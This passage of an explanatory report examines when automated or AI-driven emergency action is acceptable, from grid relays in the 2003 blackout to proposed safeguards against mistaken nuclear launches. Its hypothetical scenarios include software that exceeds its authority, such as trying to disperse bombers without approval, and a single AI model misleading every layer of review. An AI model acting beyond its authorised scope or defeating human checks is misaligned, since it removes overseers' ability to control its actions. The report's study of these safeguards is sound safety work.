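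AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, mostly ten months later. This is reassuring for elections but not for a nuclear crisis, because a leader persuaded for only ten minutes could order a strike in that time. Limiting the length of the AI's messages might reduce its influence but could also remove evidence the leader needs.

### What real review requires

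For a reviewer to stop a false alarm, five conditions have to hold:

1. The reviewer has enough time to finish a check before the decision is due.
2. Some of the evidence did not come through the machine, so the check can reveal that the machine is wrong.
3. The reviewer is competent to interpret that evidence.
4. A refusal actually stops the action.
5. The reviewer will not suffer for a refusal that was justified by the evidence available at the time.

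All five of these conditions must be met. If each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about 59 per cent of the time.

The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot operators, who had the power to hold their fire, had only a minute to decide, almost no outside information and little practice with false alarms. A call to someone who could see the wider airspace might have supplied the missing evidence. A written explanation from the computer would not have supplied it, because it would have rested on the same radar track and the same broad criteria.

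Green notes that people can lose their skills when a machine takes over part of their work. Reviewers therefore need regular practice at interpreting sensor data without seeing the software's conclusion, and some of that practice should use cases where the software is wrong.

The fifth condition is the hardest to guarantee. The Patriot crew could defend firing by showing that they had followed the rules. If they had held their fire and been wrong, they might have been killed, and any survivors would probably have found the decision harder to defend. A government can promise not to punish an officer for a reasonable refusal, but it cannot remove the fear of being hit by a missile. A safeguard should not depend on finding someone like Stanislav Petrov, who judged his alarm false despite that fear.

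A president can refuse a recommendation to launch without fear of punishment by a superior, but may have no time to evaluate it. Officers who can see the original sensor data must therefore do most of the review before the briefing. Some of them also need to examine the data when there is no alert, or nobody will notice what the machine has missed.

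## When is automatic emergency action acceptable in civil infrastructure?

Some emergencies leave almost no time for human review. When a high-voltage power line touches a tree, for example, a protective relay can disconnect it in less than a tenth of a second. Power grids and railways have used automatic protection like this for decades. Few people object, because the machines respond to measured conditions and take small steps that engineers can soon reverse. Action triggered by an AI forecast would respond to a prediction instead, and it might be much harder to undo.

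### How machines protect grids and trains

A relay measures the voltage and current on a power line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the North American blackout of 2003, describes the most common type. It divides the voltage by the current to get the line's apparent impedance. A short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage drop, so the impedance falls sharply. The relay then trips the line, which means that it opens switches called circuit breakers to disconnect it. Each relay monitors three zones:

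- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line, and the relay trips without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, with a slight delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line. It is a backup, so the relay waits one or two seconds to let equipment closer to the fault act first.

Most faults on the North American grid are temporary, and some breakers reconnect the line automatically within about half a second.

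Automatic load shedding is meant to keep a power shortage from collapsing the whole grid. Power stations have to generate as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If a large station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe). Generators disconnect themselves if the frequency falls too far, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, relays disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls to a preset level, and more blocks if it keeps falling. Operators reconnect these customers when there is enough power again.

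Japan's railways use earthquake warnings in a similar way. An earthquake sends out fast primary waves, which do little damage, and slower secondary waves, which cause most of the strong shaking. Seismometers near the coast and along the tracks detect the first waves, and a computer estimates how strongly the ground will shake. If the estimate is high enough, the system cuts power to the line, and the trains brake automatically.

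The system detects earthquakes that have already begun and does not forecast them. Suppose the primary waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and the secondary waves at 3.5. At a track 100 kilometres from the source, they arrive about 12 seconds apart, and a sensor closer to the source gives more warning. A bullet train at full speed needs more than a minute to stop, so the warning often gives it time only to slow down. A very close earthquake may give almost no warning. One derailed a bullet train in Niigata in 2004, though nobody on board was hurt.

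All these systems act on a measurement, such as voltage or ground movement, that engineers can check with a second instrument. Each action affects only one power line, some blocks of customers or the trains on one route, and recovery usually takes minutes or hours. The systems also have a long test record, because lines fail and the ground shakes often enough for engineers to measure their error rates. Under the earlier formula for when to act, even a fairly weak signal can justify stopping a train, because stopping it wrongly does so little harm.

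### How protection spread the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. At about 14:14 its alarm software stalled, and nothing alerted the operators. The main computer running the software failed at 14:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. They restarted the main computer and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

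The rest of the system was still collecting accurate readings, but the operators did not know they needed to search them by hand, and they took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. A neighbouring company phoned to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, and FirstEnergy had no record of it. Several other callers described problems that did not match the operators' screens, and the operators relied on their outdated information to discount these reports. This was an omission error, a form of automation bias, because the operators trusted the silent alarm system over the independent evidence available to them. Meanwhile, as the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes, three high-voltage lines had touched trees and gone out of service without the operators noticing.

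Power from the lost lines shifted to the remaining ones. At 16:05:57 a relay tripped a major line called Sammis-Star, although it had no short circuit. The line was carrying more than its emergency limit at a reduced voltage, which registered on the relay as a distant fault.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a line normally carries 1,000 amps at 200,000 volts, which gives an apparent impedance of 200 ohms, and its zone 3 relay trips below 110 ohms. A distant short circuit might produce 2,000 amps at 150,000 volts, or 75 ohms, and the relay should trip. But an overload of 1,700 amps at 180,000 volts gives about 106 ohms, so the relay also trips when there is no short circuit.

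Another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way in less than five minutes. Their relays were either zone 3 relays or zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like zone 3 relays. Each relay worked according to its settings and protected its own line, but this pushed more power onto the lines still working. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The Task Force concluded that these relays made the blackout spread faster and much further, though they did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below them. If the grid had deteriorated over 15 minutes or more, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected some customers in Ohio to keep power on for the rest.

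Automation also limited the damage. Automatic load shedding helped keep most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces supplied. Around Cleveland, it cut about 1,750 megawatts of demand in 11 seconds, but this was not enough. The investigators thought a different kind of load shedding, triggered by low voltage, might have reduced or even eliminated the overloads if northeast Ohio had had it. The relays responded locally, in a way that was safe for one line but dangerous for the region, and nobody had coordinated their settings to prevent a cascade.

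The software was only partly to blame for the blackout. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability standards, listed deficiencies including poor tree management, poor operator training and inadequate tools for seeing the state of the grid. It wrote that the causes were not "inanimate events" such as the failure of the alarm processor.

### Two public warnings

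A public warning can make a million people act at once, even though it doesn't control equipment directly. On 13 January 2018, during a drill at the state's emergency agency, people in Hawaii received a message saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that they should seek shelter immediately. It ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, found that the employee who sent the alert had not heard or understood that it was an exercise, and so believed that a missile was coming.

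A human in the loop caused the false alarm in Hawaii; no sensor had malfunctioned and no algorithm had made a prediction. The state's own investigation also blamed the system around the employee, citing "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

The US military's Pacific Command, which is responsible for telling the state about real missiles, quickly confirmed that there was no threat. But according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the state agency took 13 minutes to announce this on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had carried the alert. The agency could warn the whole state in seconds, but it had not prepared a cancellation message and could not withdraw the warning as quickly.

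After the false alert, Hawaii required two people to approve each alert or test and created a cancellation command. Other officers on the shift had understood that it was a drill, so a second approval would probably have stopped the alert. A second approval would be less reliable if both people could misunderstand the same recording, and a call to Pacific Command would be better evidence of whether the threat was real. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC recommended that emergency workers stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in exercises. Later that year, the FCC required broadcasters to notify it of false alerts within 24 hours of discovering them.

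Japan faced a much less certain threat in August 2024, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off its Pacific coast that can produce earthquakes of magnitude 8 or 9. Under Japanese policy, a large enough earthquake there starts a fixed procedure, which Osaka City's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* describes. The Japan Meteorological Agency announces that it is investigating, a panel of experts evaluates the evidence, and the agency issues a graded bulletin.

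This time, the agency issued its second-highest alert. In Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*, the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week at about one in several hundred. The official estimate for the next 30 years was 70 to 80 per cent, or about 1 in 1,000 per week if the risk were spread evenly. The weekly chance had risen severalfold but was still well below 1 per cent.

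Officials therefore asked residents to check their emergency supplies and evacuation plans but otherwise continue their daily lives, and told 707 municipalities to review their preparations. A leaflet from the Cabinet Office of Japan also describes a stronger response, in which people who could not escape a tsunami in time leave their homes for a week. As a reason to take a first earthquake seriously, the leaflet cites 1854, when a second huge earthquake followed about 32 hours after the first. But after the 1944 earthquake, the second came about two years later, so a week of precautions would have ended long before it.

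The advisory expired after a week without a megaquake, but that does not show it was wrong, because most such advisories would end this way even if the forecaster were perfect. If the true chance of a megaquake were 1 in 300, measuring it would take centuries of advisories. Seismologists also disagreed about whether the risk had risen much. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen argued in Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?* that the earthquake was probably too far from the historic rupture area to bring that area significantly closer to failure.

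The advisory led some towns to close their beaches, and many people found its technical language confusing. But if Toda and colleagues were right, people mostly lost a few hours and a beach holiday. A mistaken evacuation of the whole coast on the same evidence would have done far more harm, and people might have ignored the next warning.

### A test for adding AI forecasts

Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained machine learning models to detect anomalies or balance loads, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in the computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with other American agencies and partners in six countries.

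The earlier threshold formula can tell an operator whether to act on a forecast, but not whether software should act without asking. Four questions can help to decide this:

1. **Speed.** Would waiting for a person make the action useless?
2. **Reversibility.** How quickly and completely can operators undo the action?
3. **Size.** How much harm could a mistaken action do, including through its effects on neighbouring systems?
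4. **Testability.** Have there been enough real events to measure how often the forecast is wrong?

Automatic action is reasonable if people can't respond in time, the action is small and easy to reverse, and the trigger has a measured error rate. The need for speed isn't enough by itself, because nobody would have time to correct a mistake. If people do have time to respond, the forecast should go to them. If nobody can measure the error rate, the software should take no more than small precautions that do little harm when the forecast is wrong.

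**Shedding load.** Suppose disconnecting 5 per cent of customers for an hour would prevent a day-long blackout for everyone. Counting only hours without power, the formula gives a threshold of 0.05 / 24, or about 0.2 per cent. But if the software acted on forecasts that weak, it would cut people off needlessly nearly 500 times for every blackout it prevented. A forecast ten minutes ahead also gives operators time for a better response, such as starting a reserve generator.

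When a power grid's frequency is already collapsing, operators have only seconds to act. An AI system could reasonably choose which blocks of customers to disconnect, provided that a measured drop in frequency starts the process and a separate device limits the total load it can disconnect. Engineers could run the system alongside the existing relays without giving it control, and compare its choices with the relays' actions in real disturbances. They should also test what happens when many such systems act at once, because relays that each worked correctly together spread the 2003 blackout.

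If software predicts a flood, closing a dam gate can hold water back from a town downstream. Operators can reopen the gate, but the reservoir will have risen in the meantime. If more rain falls than expected, they may have to release the water when the river is already high, and in the worst case water could flow over the dam. Closing the gate is therefore easy to reverse only while the reservoir has room.

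Rivers usually rise over hours, which gives a person time to decide. Hydrologists can test forecasts against ordinary floods every year, but they have little data on the extreme floods that matter most. Flood-control software should therefore normally recommend when to close a gate and let an operator decide. It could make small adjustments alone while an independent gauge shows that the reservoir is within safe limits. Flash floods on small rivers might justify more automation, if engineers had tested it there.

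Automatically shutting down a regional grid because of a predicted cyberattack meets almost none of the conditions for acceptable automatic action. A shutdown would affect millions of people, and restarting the grid afterward can take days. Hackers have caused very few known power cuts, so there is little data for measuring the forecast's accuracy, and new attackers may use different methods. An attacker could also fake the signs of an attack to make the software cause a blackout.

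The shutdown might not help even if the forecast were correct. If the attack would only have caused a blackout, the shutdown would cause the same harm. A shutdown makes sense only if it would prevent something worse, such as the destruction of large transformers that take months to replace. The speed of cyberattacks is a good reason to automate smaller steps, such as blocking a suspicious remote connection, but not to automate a regional shutdown based on a forecast.

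### What do the rules require?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft defines a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The organisation using the system must also have official status as a critical entity, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

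In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown is high-risk, but AI that warns a control centre of a likely power cut is not, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage by itself. This distinction is hard to defend, since in both cases a person acts on the software's output. It also leaves out missed warnings. FirstEnergy's alarm software could not cause a power cut by itself either, but its operators took no action because it gave no alarms.

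AI that only monitors a grid's communications for cyberattacks is not high-risk. Connecting it to a shutdown switch would presumably change that, because the AI would then control the grid. Operators cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias. The Act requires checks by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so it would not require Hawaii's two-person rule for a power grid. A stop button would be little use against software that finishes its work in a tenth of a second, so most oversight of fast systems has to happen beforehand, through setting limits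 and testing.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses too much on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The 2003 blackout supports their concern about context. The computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the control room, and a warning in a software manual would not have fixed that.

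These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until August 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so a private utility could run an exempt system for a long time.

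Guidance from CISA and its partners says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure the process can revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events, and train staff to check the AI against other sensors. This advice would have helped in Ohio, but it is voluntary.

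The EU law and the guidance leave the hardest decisions to operators. Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk, and CISA recommends safety thresholds, but neither specifies how many false alarms are acceptable or how long a reviewer needs. A utility that wants to let AI disconnect customers would have to decide how many the AI may cut off before a person must approve.

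## Which safeguards are proposed, and which failure does each address?

Nuclear-armed states already have some safeguards against a mistaken launch. The United States expects two kinds of sensor to detect an attack, and no officer in a missile crew can launch a weapon alone. Most safeguards designed for AI are still proposals. They would stop different failures, and several would fail together if they relied on the same software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a magazine feature, calls for security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

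### Separating forecasts from action

The most direct safeguard is to limit what a forecasting system can access. Kimball proposes that AI used for early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, so that faulty or hacked warning software could not cause a launch. He would also forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or to suggest new ones once a nuclear war has begun. Under both rules, officers could use software to estimate how likely an attack was, but people would write the list of responses and a separate system would transmit any launch order.

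The missing connection prevents the software from acting alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls AI for automated retaliation highly risky and advises against it. The ban on choosing targets addresses bad recommendations, such as destroying the whole Russian arsenal to prevent the launch of one missile, but planners would need longer to prepare new options. Neither rule stops a president from acting on a false forecast.

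The separation could also weaken. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a low-risk task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. A warning program might start showing similar past crises beside its forecast, then add what leaders did in each. At that point it would in effect be making recommendations. A hurried staff officer could also paste the forecast into a chatbot and ask what to do.

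In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries about this kind of informal use. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule requires little effort, but it works only if people know when they have used AI. An analyst may receive a summary from another agency without knowing that a language model wrote it.

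Experts disagree about how much AI companies can contribute. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable thought companies should adopt voluntary red lines against putting their models in charge of a nuclear launch. Kimball thinks we cannot count on the people who profit from AI, and wants legislation and international agreements. His doubt seems reasonable, since a company can drop a voluntary rule when a large customer objects.

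### Firebreaks

Some software, such as the program that composes the message carrying a president's order, has to stay connected to the command system. A *firebreak* is an automatic block for such cases. In Kimball's version, it would prevent any step leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human had approved it. If a faulty program tried to send American bombers into the air, the firebreak would stop the order because no human had authorised it.

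Nuclear forces already have similar safeguards for launch orders. According to *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), nuclear states use cryptographic authentication so that their forces obey only genuine orders. They also limit how much of the force any one compromised part of the command system can reach. A firebreak would extend these protections to earlier steps, such as raising the alert level.

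Defining a launch is easy, but listing every step that counts as escalation is much harder. Moving leaders to a bunker, for example, protects them, but a rival may see it as preparation for war. If the list is too short, dangerous steps will get through, but if it is too long, officers will spend their days approving trivial requests and may stop reading them. A fault in the firebreak could also block a genuine order, which commanders would regard as a threat to deterrence.

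A firebreak can check that a person approved an action, so it protects against software that exceeds its authority. It does not protect against a convincing false alarm, because it cannot detect whether the person who approved the action was misled.

The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to work out specific designs. Specialists will list possible measures, test them in tabletop exercises based on the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The partners describe earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot", so detailed designs are still some way off.

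### Confirmation from a different kind of sensor

The American two-sensor rule protects against false detections. AI could strengthen it, and Agahi suggests using software to search the readings for unusual patterns that reveal a faulty sensor. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) recommends keeping redundant systems alongside AI so that one failure does not disable the whole system.

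Governments may not know whether their sensors are still independent. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control, and communications systems, and that many ordinary military networks can feed information into them. Two offices might unknowingly buy the same AI model to clean up data from different sensors. Shanahan therefore wants a full survey of where AI influences nuclear decisions, including through intelligence and conventional weapons systems.

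A stricter rule would require one of the two confirmations to come from a team that works from the original sensor data and never sees the software's conclusion. The team would need its own training and its own line to the president's advisers. This would cost money and might delay confirmation by a few minutes, and it would be hard to keep skilled people in a job where almost nothing happens.

Governments should also forbid officers to count a forecast of a foreign leader's intentions as one of the two confirmations, as NORAD reportedly did with strategic intelligence during the Cold War.

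### A second person and more time

A two-person rule protects against one person's mistake, panic or malice. Torges lists it among the safeguards that nuclear states have developed, along with letting subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. But in the United States the rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

Torges explains why this is hard to change. Commanders tend to want authentication because it protects their control. Requiring a second person's approval limits that control, and the commander usually has to agree to the requirement. We should therefore expect two-person rules to spread more easily among officers than among presidents.

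Automation can also remove checks that nobody wrote down. Torges gives the example of a pilot who leads several drones instead of human wingmen. The wingmen could have questioned a strange order, but the drones will obey it. In a nuclear chain of command, every officer who passes on a message might notice that something is wrong, and a program that replaces five of them removes five chances to catch the error. Adding a second person at the end would not restore these chances if both people relied on the same false information.

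More time to decide whether to launch would help against a wider range of errors, because most past false alarms were recognised as false within minutes. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. A president who did not have to launch before enemy missiles landed could wait for radar data or a reply from Moscow. At the roundtable, one panellist argued that the slowness of human channels, such as diplomacy, helps to calm a crisis.

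The drawback is that a real attack might destroy missiles the president could have launched. This matters less to a country with submarines hidden at sea. The safeguard would fail if leaders came to believe that an enemy's AI had found those submarines.

### Presenting several explanations

A single forecast can hide the explanation that matters most. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made this complaint in 1990 about American intelligence on the Soviet war scare. In two 1984 estimates, analysts stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of war was propaganda. Analysts explained away facts that did not fit. For example, they attributed new high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to an exercise, but the posts stayed in operation long after it ended.

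The Board wanted analysts to set out every major explanation in full and give each one two weights: the probability that it is correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 the possible explanations were that the Soviet Union was spreading propaganda to slow the American military build-up, that Kremlin factions were exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons, or that Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. The Board thought an analyst could reasonably have considered genuine fear the least likely. But wrongly rejecting it was the most dangerous mistake, because the United States might then have carried on with exercises that looked like preparations for war.

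We can now apply the method to an ambiguous warning. Satellites detect heat signatures at Russian missile bases, and Russia has moved its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. The numbers below are invented. The last column multiplies the two weights, which is one simple way to combine them.

| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia is preparing to attack | 10% | 100 | 10 |
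| Russia is protecting its forces because it fears an American attack | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| The sensors or software are wrong | 30% | 10 | 3 |

If analysts report all three explanations, the president's best response is to take precautions that Russia is unlikely to see as threatening. Officials could check the sensors, quietly move some leaders to safety and call Moscow, while keeping the bombers on the ground. A president who heard only the most likely explanation might ignore a 10 per cent chance of attack, while hearing only about that chance might lead the president to send bombers into the air and convince Moscow that its fears were justified.

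The ranking depends on guesses. If the probabilities were 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the products would be 30, 25 and 2, and preparation for an attack would come first. But the president could see what had changed, which is much harder with a single confidence score.

This proposal deals most directly with forecasts that provoke the event they predict, because it makes analysts consider how the other side sees them. It is too slow to begin when missiles may be eight minutes away, so analysts would have to prepare the main explanations in advance. It also fails if the table omits the true explanation, such as a third country feeding false data to the satellites. If one AI system wrote all the explanations and assigned the weights, the table would look balanced but would contain only one program's judgment. The Board expected the method to survive only if policymakers insisted on it.

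### Testing before deployment

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes a standard way to test AI for nuclear use. Testers would measure how often a system invents information when given data like the data it would handle in service. They would also watch how operators use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system as an enemy might. Several defence offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write the standard, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it.

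Such tests could catch software faults and show whether operators defer too readily to the system. But Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use, and nobody can test the system on a real nuclear attack. Suitable testers may also be scarce. Roundtable participants complained that policymakers often do not understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations.

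Saltini and Pan would go further and set a limit on the risk itself. They borrow this approach from civil nuclear power, where American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety equipment. By 1986 the regulators had also set a numerical goal of less than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a reactor would have a large radioactive release. Saltini and Pan illustrate the approach with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet. The regulator sets the height and lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

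For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Engineers would estimate it with an event tree, a diagram of everything that would have to go wrong. Suppose software falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct the report 1 time in 100, officers fail to catch it 1 time in 10, and the president then launches 1 time in 10. The annual risk is:

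0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

This is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the proposed limit. The government would have to remove the software or strengthen the checks, even though a human was in the loop. The main advantage of a numerical limit is that meeting it depends on how well that person catches false alarms. A promise to involve a person is kept whether they catch 90 per cent of false alarms or none.

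It would be hard to verify that a system met the limit. Barrett and colleagues' average estimate of the existing risk, 2 per cent a year, is 200,000 times the limit, and even the low end of their range is 2,000 times the limit. Showing directly that a system met it, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million years without an accident. Engineers would therefore have to estimate the system's risk from the risks of its parts, and the parts that involve people are the hardest to measure. Saltini and Pan admit that this may be impossible, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. They reply that governments would then at least have learned how little their promises guarantee. That is a good reply, but a government that wanted its new system could choose optimistic figures and declare it safe.

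### Reviews and audits

A system that was safe when it entered service can become unsafe as its software or surroundings change. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for regular fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These independent reviews examine the whole nuclear enterprise to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

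Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Reviewers would need to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support as well as the launch system. Such a review could find a weakness shared across these systems that no single office would notice. But it would require access to some of a country's most secret systems, and a software update could soon make some of its findings obsolete.

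Audits would check whether staff follow the rules from day to day. An auditor might discover that analysts had stopped comparing AI summaries with the original data. Kimball wants independent audits, along with regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. He also suggests that governments report to a standing international group of experts.

However, an audit measures practice against a standard, and states have not yet agreed on one. Foreign auditors would almost certainly not get access to warning software, while domestic ones may depend on the government they are auditing. Publishing the results could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Audits will therefore probably be limited, perhaps with a secret report to legislators, but they would still be better than unchecked promises.

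### Communication between rivals

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for incidents involving AI. A hotline lets a government explain its own false alarm before a rival reacts to it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Otherwise, an attack by a malfunctioning program could look like a deliberate attempt to disable those systems before a war.

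Neither proposal had official endorsement when the experts published them in September 2026. Later that month, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. It is the only AI-specific measure in this section that governments have publicly agreed to set up.

A hotline costs little, but messages can fail to get through, as Norway's launch notice did in 1995. According to the Board, the Kremlin refused in 1984 to receive an envoy with a message from President Reagan. A message may also arrive too late. Jiang warns that automated cyberattacks could escalate faster than people can intervene, and a call could then only help limit the damage.

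### One false warning

Suppose that a government has adopted all these safeguards, and that during a crisis its forecasting program puts the chance of a Russian launch within twelve hours at 40 per cent. An hour later, sunlight reflecting off clouds causes satellite software to report five missiles. Russia has not launched anything. The warning would meet the safeguards in roughly this order:

1. Software compares the heat readings with those of known launches and may flag them as unusual.
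2. The satellite program tries to disperse the bombers, and a firebreak blocks the order because no person has approved it.
3. Ground radars find no missiles, so officers do not confirm an attack. The 40 per cent forecast cannot take the radar's place.
4. A separate team examines the original satellite data and reports that sunlight is a possible cause.
5. The president's advisers consider the prepared explanations and call Moscow.
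6. If doubt remains, the president can wait, because the country's submarines could still retaliate.

The radar would probably end the alarm, as it could have in 1983. The later steps matter if the radar is out of service or has detected something unrelated.

Now suppose that one AI program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, and that its developers trained it on simulated attacks that all began under similar sky conditions. It classifies the reflections as missiles, then misreads noise in the radar data as their tracks. Both sets of data now appear to show an attack, which satisfies the two-sensor rule. The officers and any second person who must approve the response read the program's summary and agree with it. The firebreak lets the order through because a human has authorised it, and the missile crews receive an authenticated command. Tests before deployment might have missed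 the fault if they used the same simulations.

In the earlier event tree, only 1 false report in 1,000 got past both the other sensors and the officers. If 1 false report in 20 came from a fault that misled both, about 51 in 1,000 would get past them, and the annual risk of a mistaken launch would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

Three safeguards could still stop the launch because they do not depend on the program. The separate team can look at the original data, Moscow can deny the attack, and the president can wait to see whether anything lands. A government that can adopt only a few safeguards should probably start with these, although a denial from Moscow would be weak evidence because an attacker would deny it too.

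### When delay makes an emergency worse

Every added check takes time, and a real attack may leave very little. The political scientist Nathan Orlando warns in the journal *Survival* that hypersonic weapons and ways of evading radar could leave leaders as little as three minutes, according to RTVI's Russian news summary, *Американский Think Tank*. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have less time than the United States and Russia. Saltini adds that operators who distrust an AI system may hesitate when speed matters. If leaders die while waiting for a second approval, their country may be unable to respond, and an enemy who expects this may be more willing to attack.

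Supporters of an automatic "dead hand" accept this argument and conclude that a machine should guarantee retaliation. Orlando disagrees because he considers time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation essential to deterrence.

The objection is still partly right, because in some civil emergencies, such as a collapsing power grid, waiting for approval would guarantee the disaster. Delay is also dangerous for a small nuclear state whose weapons are all at known bases. Making those weapons harder to destroy would help such a state more than requiring a third signature.

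The objection is much weaker for a country whose forces can survive an attack. In the earlier satellite example, about 91 of every 100 single-sensor alarms were false. Waiting for radar would delay the response to about nine real attacks but could prevent up to 91 mistaken responses. Governments can also reduce the delay by having different teams run checks at the same time, so that three two-minute checks take two minutes instead of six.

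Leaders may abandon slow safeguards when they are most frightened. Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis the United States and Russia would accept a warning from a single kind of sensor. If so, they would lose the best-established safeguard, confirmation by a second kind of sensor, just when a false alarm is most likely to start a war. Governments should therefore practise their safeguards under realistic deadlines and decide beforehand which ones nobody may waive.

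The table lists the main failure that each safeguard addresses, what could still defeat it, and whether governments have adopted it.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What could defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between warning AI and launch authority | Software launches weapons by itself | People act on a false forecast | Proposed |
| No AI in nuclear target selection | Software recommends a disastrous strike | Staff ask another program for advice | Proposed |
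| Firebreaks | Software exceeds its authority | A misled person approves the action | Proposed for AI; authentication of launch orders already in use |
| Two kinds of sensor | A sensor reports an attack that is not happening | One program interprets both | In use in the United States |
| Two-person rule | One person's error, panic or malice | Both people see the same false picture | In use for American missile crews, but not for the president's decision |
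| Less reliance on prompt retaliation | Leaders decide before the evidence is clear | Fear that the country's weapons will not survive | Proposed |
| Several weighted explanations | Leaders trust one forecast or misread a rival's fear | The true explanation is missing | Recommended in 1990 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | Software faults and overtrusting operators | Unrealistic tests | Proposed |
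| Numerical limit on accidental launch | Human control that catches few errors | Optimistic or unmeasurable estimates | Proposed |
| AI-informed fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses spread across many systems | Secrecy and later software updates | Proposed |
| Independent audits | Staff stop following the rules | Poor standards or limited access | Proposed |
| Crisis communication on AI | A rival takes an accident for an attack | A late, lost or disbelieved message | US–China channel announced in 2026, without a definition of an incident |
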